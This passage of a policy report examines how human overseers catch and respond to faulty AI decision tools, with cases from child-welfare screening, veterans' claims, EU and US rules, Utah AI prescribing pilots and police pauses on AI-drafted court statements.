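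Staff overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool displayed as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, but 57% of those it displayed that way by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. These decisions seem to have been sound, since after investigation the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

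De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Staff knew what the caller had said and could still open the original records, where the values were correct. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, so newer staff might do less well.

However, the same researchers stress in a reanalysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), that the fault did not affect reports at random. Reports with scores that were too low may have involved obvious dangers that the model didn't take into account. If so, staff could have chosen those reports without noticing that the scores were wrong.

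The reanalysis also found a hint of automation bias. In 41 reports, the system wrongly displayed the flag that required a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated these more often than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. This is compatible with the 2020 result, since a wrong flag may influence staff less than a correct one but still have some effect. With only 41 reports, neither difference is firmly established.

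*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners in the county chose to investigate more often than junior ones when the reports and scores were similar. If one group in a comparison has more senior staff, a difference caused by experience may look like an effect of the tool.

### Using overrides to detect a fault

The overall override rate is ambiguous, but the Allegheny figures suggest a way to learn more from overrides. Suppose staff receive 1,000 reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15. At the rates above, if there were no fault, staff would investigate 300 of them and 45 families would receive services. If a fault had lowered the scores of 100 of these reports, staff would investigate 330 and about 70 families would receive services.

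The rise in investigations is only about two standard errors, but the rise in families receiving services is almost four. An office should therefore track how often investigations confirm that staff were right to act despite a modest score. This takes longer than counting overrides, and it works only while staff are willing to disagree with the tool. If automation bias grows, staff will override the tool less often, leaving fewer cases that could reveal its errors.

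### A randomised trial of scores

Automation bias may explain the rising acceptance rate in the NHS chest X-ray study. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found more encouraging results in a randomised trial in a Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide which reports to investigate.

The trial randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time someone reported it, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for one group, while the same screen showed no score for the other. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

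Access to the scores reduced injury-related hospital visits by 6 percentage points, or 29%, without changing the overall rate of investigation. The teams' notes suggest they paid more attention to information the score left out, such as new details in the call and which adult had custody. They did not simply investigate more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did at least as well as the tool would have done alone, though the estimate is imprecise.

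Hospital records were a good measure of outcomes because they exist whether or not anyone investigates the family. The tool predicted removal from home, which is very unlikely without an investigation.

In the trial, teams working without the scores investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children. When teams had the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no measurable increase in harm. However, using the tool alone would have increased disparities for Hispanic and low-income children. These results support giving staff the scores but letting staff make the decisions.

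Nobody deliberately showed these teams wrong scores, so the trial cannot establish how they would respond to a faulty tool. The teams had also practised with examples in which following the score would be a mistake, so automation bias may be greater in offices without such training.

### The dispute over veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support in December 2021. It collects a veteran's medical records, searches them for key terms and writes a summary. If the evidence seems insufficient, it orders a medical examination. A human rater then decides how much compensation the veteran should receive.

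The VA has a legal duty to help veterans gather evidence, and it counts its errors in doing so. The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, reports that the count rose from about 66,000 in fiscal 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal 2026. The share of decisions that senior reviewers sent back rose from 23% to 35%.

The Beam links the increase to automation, but the VA says there is no evidence for this. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, points out that the number of denials going to such reviews quadrupled between 2020 and 2026, so reviewers find more errors. That could explain much of the increase, since four times 66,000 is 264,000. But it does not explain why reviewers send back a larger share, and Slaven did not address that figure when The Beam raised it.

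But the larger share does not prove that the tool is responsible. Veterans may have become better at choosing which decisions to challenge, or reviewers may have become stricter. The published figures don't separate human errors from automated ones, and they include only errors in claims that veterans appealed.

The VA also cites an accuracy rate of nearly 94%, from a sample that includes approved claims. This rate counts each medical condition separately, so many claims can contain errors even when the rate is high. If errors were independent, a claim covering five conditions would have about a 27% chance of containing at least one error.

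Individual cases suggest how the tool could cause errors. Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. In a 2025 appeal over asthma, a judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's records. These cases show that the tool can fail, but they don't show whether it fails more often than staff working without it.

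### What would settle it

The VA would first need a record of every claim on which the tool was used, including what it summarised and whether it ordered an examination. Auditors could then check random samples of claims processed with and without the tool, whether or not the veteran had appealed. But a simple comparison could mislead, because the tool handles only certain conditions, which may be easier or harder to document than others.

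The VA could remove this difference by randomly assigning some claims for conditions the tool covers to staff alone. To detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%, auditors would need to check about 3,800 claims in each group. The tool was handling 50,000 claims a month by April 2026, so finding enough claims would not be difficult.

If the VA won't withhold the tool at random, it could introduce the tool at different offices on different dates. Suppose errors rise from 10% to 16% of claims at offices that receive the tool, and from 10% to 14% at offices still waiting for it. The tool then accounts for two of the six percentage points, provided that error rates at both sets of offices would have risen by the same amount without it. Choosing the order of the offices at random would make that assumption safer. The VA has extended the tool to more offices and conditions over several years,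 so its old records may allow a similar comparison.

Results for each condition would also help the VA decide what to redirect. If the extra errors occurred only in asthma claims, for example, staff could take back those claims and leave the others to the tool. But the VA plans to use the tool on 90% of all claims by the end of 2027, which would leave few claims handled without it for comparison.

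## Rules that require monitoring and suspension

Michigan Medicine and Amsterdam each switched off a tool on their own judgement. Newer rules in the European Union and the United States require monitoring and sometimes require an organisation to stop using a tool. These rules are much more precise about who must act than about how bad the results must be before they have to act.

### The EU AI Act

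The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to high-risk systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit, and AI in many medical devices. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a city.

| Article | Who must act | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider, when designing the system | None | Make sure the people overseeing the system can override its output and stop it safely |
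| 72 | Provider | None | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |
| 20 | Provider | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell deployers |
| 26 | Deployer | Reason to think that normal use may present a risk | Tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use |

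Article 14 refers to a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. A welfare model can be switched off, but Waymo's cars were still blocking streets after the company suspended its service. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital therefore can't rely only on nurses who notice that alerts are failing but lack the authority to turn them off.

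The duty to suspend falls on the deployer. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the quality of their monitoring depends partly on what the provider wrote. If the instructions don't mention charting the flag rate for each scanner, a hospital may never do it. The text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires the deployer to report a serious incident, such as a death, immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

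The Act sets no numerical threshold for suspension. Its definition of risk, taken from EU product law, covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. If a tool suddenly flagged three times as many patients, the hospital would have to judge whether that was enough to require suspension. Without labels, a hospital might never have reason to suspect that accuracy had fallen.

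The suspension duty also applies only to use that follows the tool's instructions. A hospital that gave children's X-rays to a tool meant for adults would instead break the part of Article 26 that requires deployers to follow the instructions. Deployers who control the input data must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. An input gate that sends children's X-rays to a radiologist would be one way to comply.

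Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, according to the trade association Leaseurope, on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other products. The National Law Review puts employment, education and law enforcement in the first group and medical devices in the second. Separate EU rules already require makers of medical devices to monitor them after sale. The European Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring, according to a Future of Privacy Forum timeline (2026).

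### US federal agencies

US federal agencies already have to follow rules on their use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The veterans' claims tool would qualify as high-impact only if its summaries count as a principal basis for the human rater's decision.

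Agencies must monitor high-impact tools for changes in the tool, its data or the setting where they use it. These changes would include a scanner update or a new patient population. Where practicable, agencies must also provide a fail-safe that limits serious harm.

The memo gives two grounds for discontinuing an AI tool. Agencies need a plan to discontinue a tool that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but the memo doesn't define that level. From 3 April 2026, they also had to discontinue any high-impact use that lacked the minimum safeguards, such as testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. The second ground is easier to enforce because an outsider can check whether a monitoring plan exists. But it has little to do with accuracy, since it applies even to a good tool that lacks an impact assessment. If a poor tool has all its documents, an agency can keep using it until someone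 decides that its performance is inadequate.

In the impact assessment, agencies must compare the tool's expected benefit with their existing process and consider the effects of not using AI. The EU's suspension duty does not include this comparison, and Amsterdam's pilot did not resolve how its tool compared with the fallback.

There are two main exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, though they must apply the safeguards where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular tool after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

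The memo replaced a similar one from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy by researchers, companies and civil society. When a commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using a tool, OMB (2024) answered that the AI in Government Act supported such orders.

### What agencies did at the deadline

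The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every AI use that fell short, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs recorded its safeguards for 90 high-impact tools in use, and retired four others or moved them back to development.

Other agencies reclassified their tools. The Department of Energy, for example, decided that two office assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot, were no longer high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. That may well be correct, since a general writing aid is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But an agency can also reclassify a tool that does need safeguards to avoid suspending it.

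The Department of Homeland Security published its AI inventory update three months late. It had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department's border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the previously listed safeguards. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department has not met even the government's minimal standards of transparency.

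Official advice has also narrowed the rule's reach. The memo presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026).

US policy on monitoring is less developed for medical devices. In September 2025, the Food and Drug Administration asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, including which measures to track, where the data should come from and what should trigger a closer evaluation. The request created no new duties. Manufacturers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a gradual rise in missed pneumonias could easily go unreported because no single miss looks like a malfunction.

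### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah bases the level of physician review for an AI prescribing app on how many patients the app has served. Since October 2026, Nolla Health's app has been allowed to prescribe acne creams and gels to adults in the state without a doctor writing the prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample.

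HealthDay reports monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes weekly checks. The app also leaves the decision to a physician when its confidence is low. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists severe acne, pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions.

NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's app agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in the company's internal tests. Suppose physicians normally disagree with 4% of the app's prescriptions, and the state wants an alarm that sounds less than 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The same calculation as for random audits of chest X-rays then shows what each stage can detect. The last row assumes 200 prescriptions a month and a 10% sample.

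| Prescriptions reviewed | Highest disagreement rate consistent with finding none | Disagreements needed for an alarm | True rate that sets off the alarm 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 3% | 8 | 10% |
| Next 400 | 0.7% | 24 | 7% |
| Monthly sample of 20 | 14% | 3 | 20% |

The second stage is the most sensitive, but its reviews come too late to stop a bad prescription. If physicians disagreed with 4% of prescriptions, 16 of the 400 patients would already have received one that the physician would have changed. The monthly sample is much less sensitive. Physicians could combine five months of samples to reach 100 reviews, but by then the app would have issued 1,000 prescriptions. If 10% of them were wrong, the reviewers would have seen about ten of the 100 mistakes.

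Rare mistakes are harder still to find. If the app wrongly prescribed to an excluded patient once in every 1,000 prescriptions, the first 500 reviews would have only a 39% chance of including such a case. In the last stage, a 10% sample would miss nine out of ten of these mistakes. The company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, which would help if the patient had a visible reaction, but less so if the app mistook another skin disease for acne and the cream merely failed to work.

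Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error. Two physicians may choose different creams for the same face, so judging the 4% requires knowing how often they do. If the reviewing physicians see the app's choice first, they may agree with it too readily.

The pilot moves from one stage to the next based on patient numbers. The published descriptions mention no disagreement rate that would return prescriptions to full review. Instead, companies in Utah's programme send the state data and meet officials every month to discuss risks and possible adjustments, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Two other companies whose health pilots the state approved need written permission before they reduce human oversight, HealthDay reports. This lets officials look at the results first, but doesn't commit them to restoring oversight later.

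### Police statements in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales redirected a type of task away from AI tools before anyone had measured the tools' error rates. In June 2026, Alex Murray, who heads the national centre Police.AI, told forces to pause using commercial AI tools to prepare material for court. The tasks included turning officers' interviews into statements and preparing documents for disclosure to the defence, according to VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*. The instruction's scope is unclear. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* describes an order to forces across both nations, but also reports Murray saying he had intervened "in some cases".

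Murray was concerned that forces had started using the tools before completing full assessments. An earlier error by Microsoft Copilot had also served as a warning. Thorne recounts in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that West Midlands Police used Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on visiting football supporters, and it described disorder at an earlier match that had never taken place.

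The pause did not apply to other uses, and Murray still supported AI for searching CCTV footage and for reviewing child-abuse material so that officers don't have to watch it. Treating these uses differently makes sense if officers check what the software finds against the original footage. A false sentence in a statement can be harder to spot, and may influence a charge or a trial before anyone notices it.

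During a pause, officers would write the documents themselves, which is slow. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* cites an estimate that officers spent 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases that prosecutors then decided needed no further action. Thorne points out that checking every important claim in an AI draft would use up some of the time saved. Officers can also make mistakes, and the case for the pause would be stronger with a count of errors in both AI-drafted and officer-written statements.

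Murray said that AI in criminal justice must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". That standard is demanding, but it doesn't specify how many errors in 1,000 statements would be acceptable. Police forces may need to know soon, because the Home Office plans to pilot AI summaries of digital evidence and extend them to all forces in 2027.

Similarly, prosecutors in Connecticut imposed a moratorium on AI-written criminal reports so that police could test the software and set rules, according to Mahony, in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*. One such program, used in Utah, had picked up a film's soundtrack and written in a report that an officer had turned into a frog.

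### Fixed limits or discretion

A fixed stopping limit is a number, chosen in advance, that triggers suspension or closer review. Its main advantage is that people who depend on a tool can't quietly change the standard when results are bad. This is a practical concern at Homeland Security, which adopted a policy in October 2026 that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including the list of prohibited uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

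However, a limit works well only if it uses a suitable measure. A hospital that suspended the earlier pneumonia tool whenever its positive predictive value fell below 30% would lose it every summer, because fewer patients are ill then. An official with discretion could investigate the cause of the drop before deciding whether to suspend the tool.

The other argument for discretion is that withdrawing a useful tool also does harm. Suppose a tool makes 80 errors on 1,000 patients, which is more than its limit allows. Doctors would make errors on 6% of patients but can treat only 500. Suspending the tool would cut errors from 80 to 30 but leave 500 patients untreated, so it is better only if one error does more harm than leaving ten patients untreated.

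The answer will differ between treatments. Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have none, according to KDXU, but most people can wait for an acne cream. Missing a heart medicine or getting the wrong one is more serious. Utah faced this choice with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many of those deaths the tool would prevent.

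In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list, a partial redirection that a simple stopping limit would not have produced.

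The pilot's safeguards required physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, and automatically sent complex cases to clinicians, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" under such designs.

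Fixed limits are easiest to defend when crossing one has a mild consequence. Utah could return Nolla's prescriptions to advance review whenever physicians disagreed with eight or more in a batch of 100. Some batches would cross this limit by chance, but at 200 prescriptions a month, a false alarm would add only 180 reviews a month. These would take a physician six hours at two minutes each, and no patient would lose access to treatment.

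For full suspension, a default limit that an official can override by publishing the reasons may work better. The waivers in M-25-21 come close to this, but they apply to missing safeguards, not to poor results. They also depend on agencies giving reasons, which Homeland Security's border agency did not do when it downgraded its identity tool.

### Where the cases go

Neither Article 26 nor M-25-21 specifies who should take over a suspended tool's work, how accurate the replacement must be, or how well the tool must perform before it can be used again. An organisation could follow either rule and still leave the suspended tool's cases waiting.

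LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* covers a November 2026 report by London Assembly member Marina Ahmad, who wants London's Metropolitan Police to have a tested fallback for every AI system it relies on. She also recommends that newer officers keep doing some of the work by hand, so that they can tell when a tool is wrong. They would need the same practice to take over if the force had to switch the tool off.
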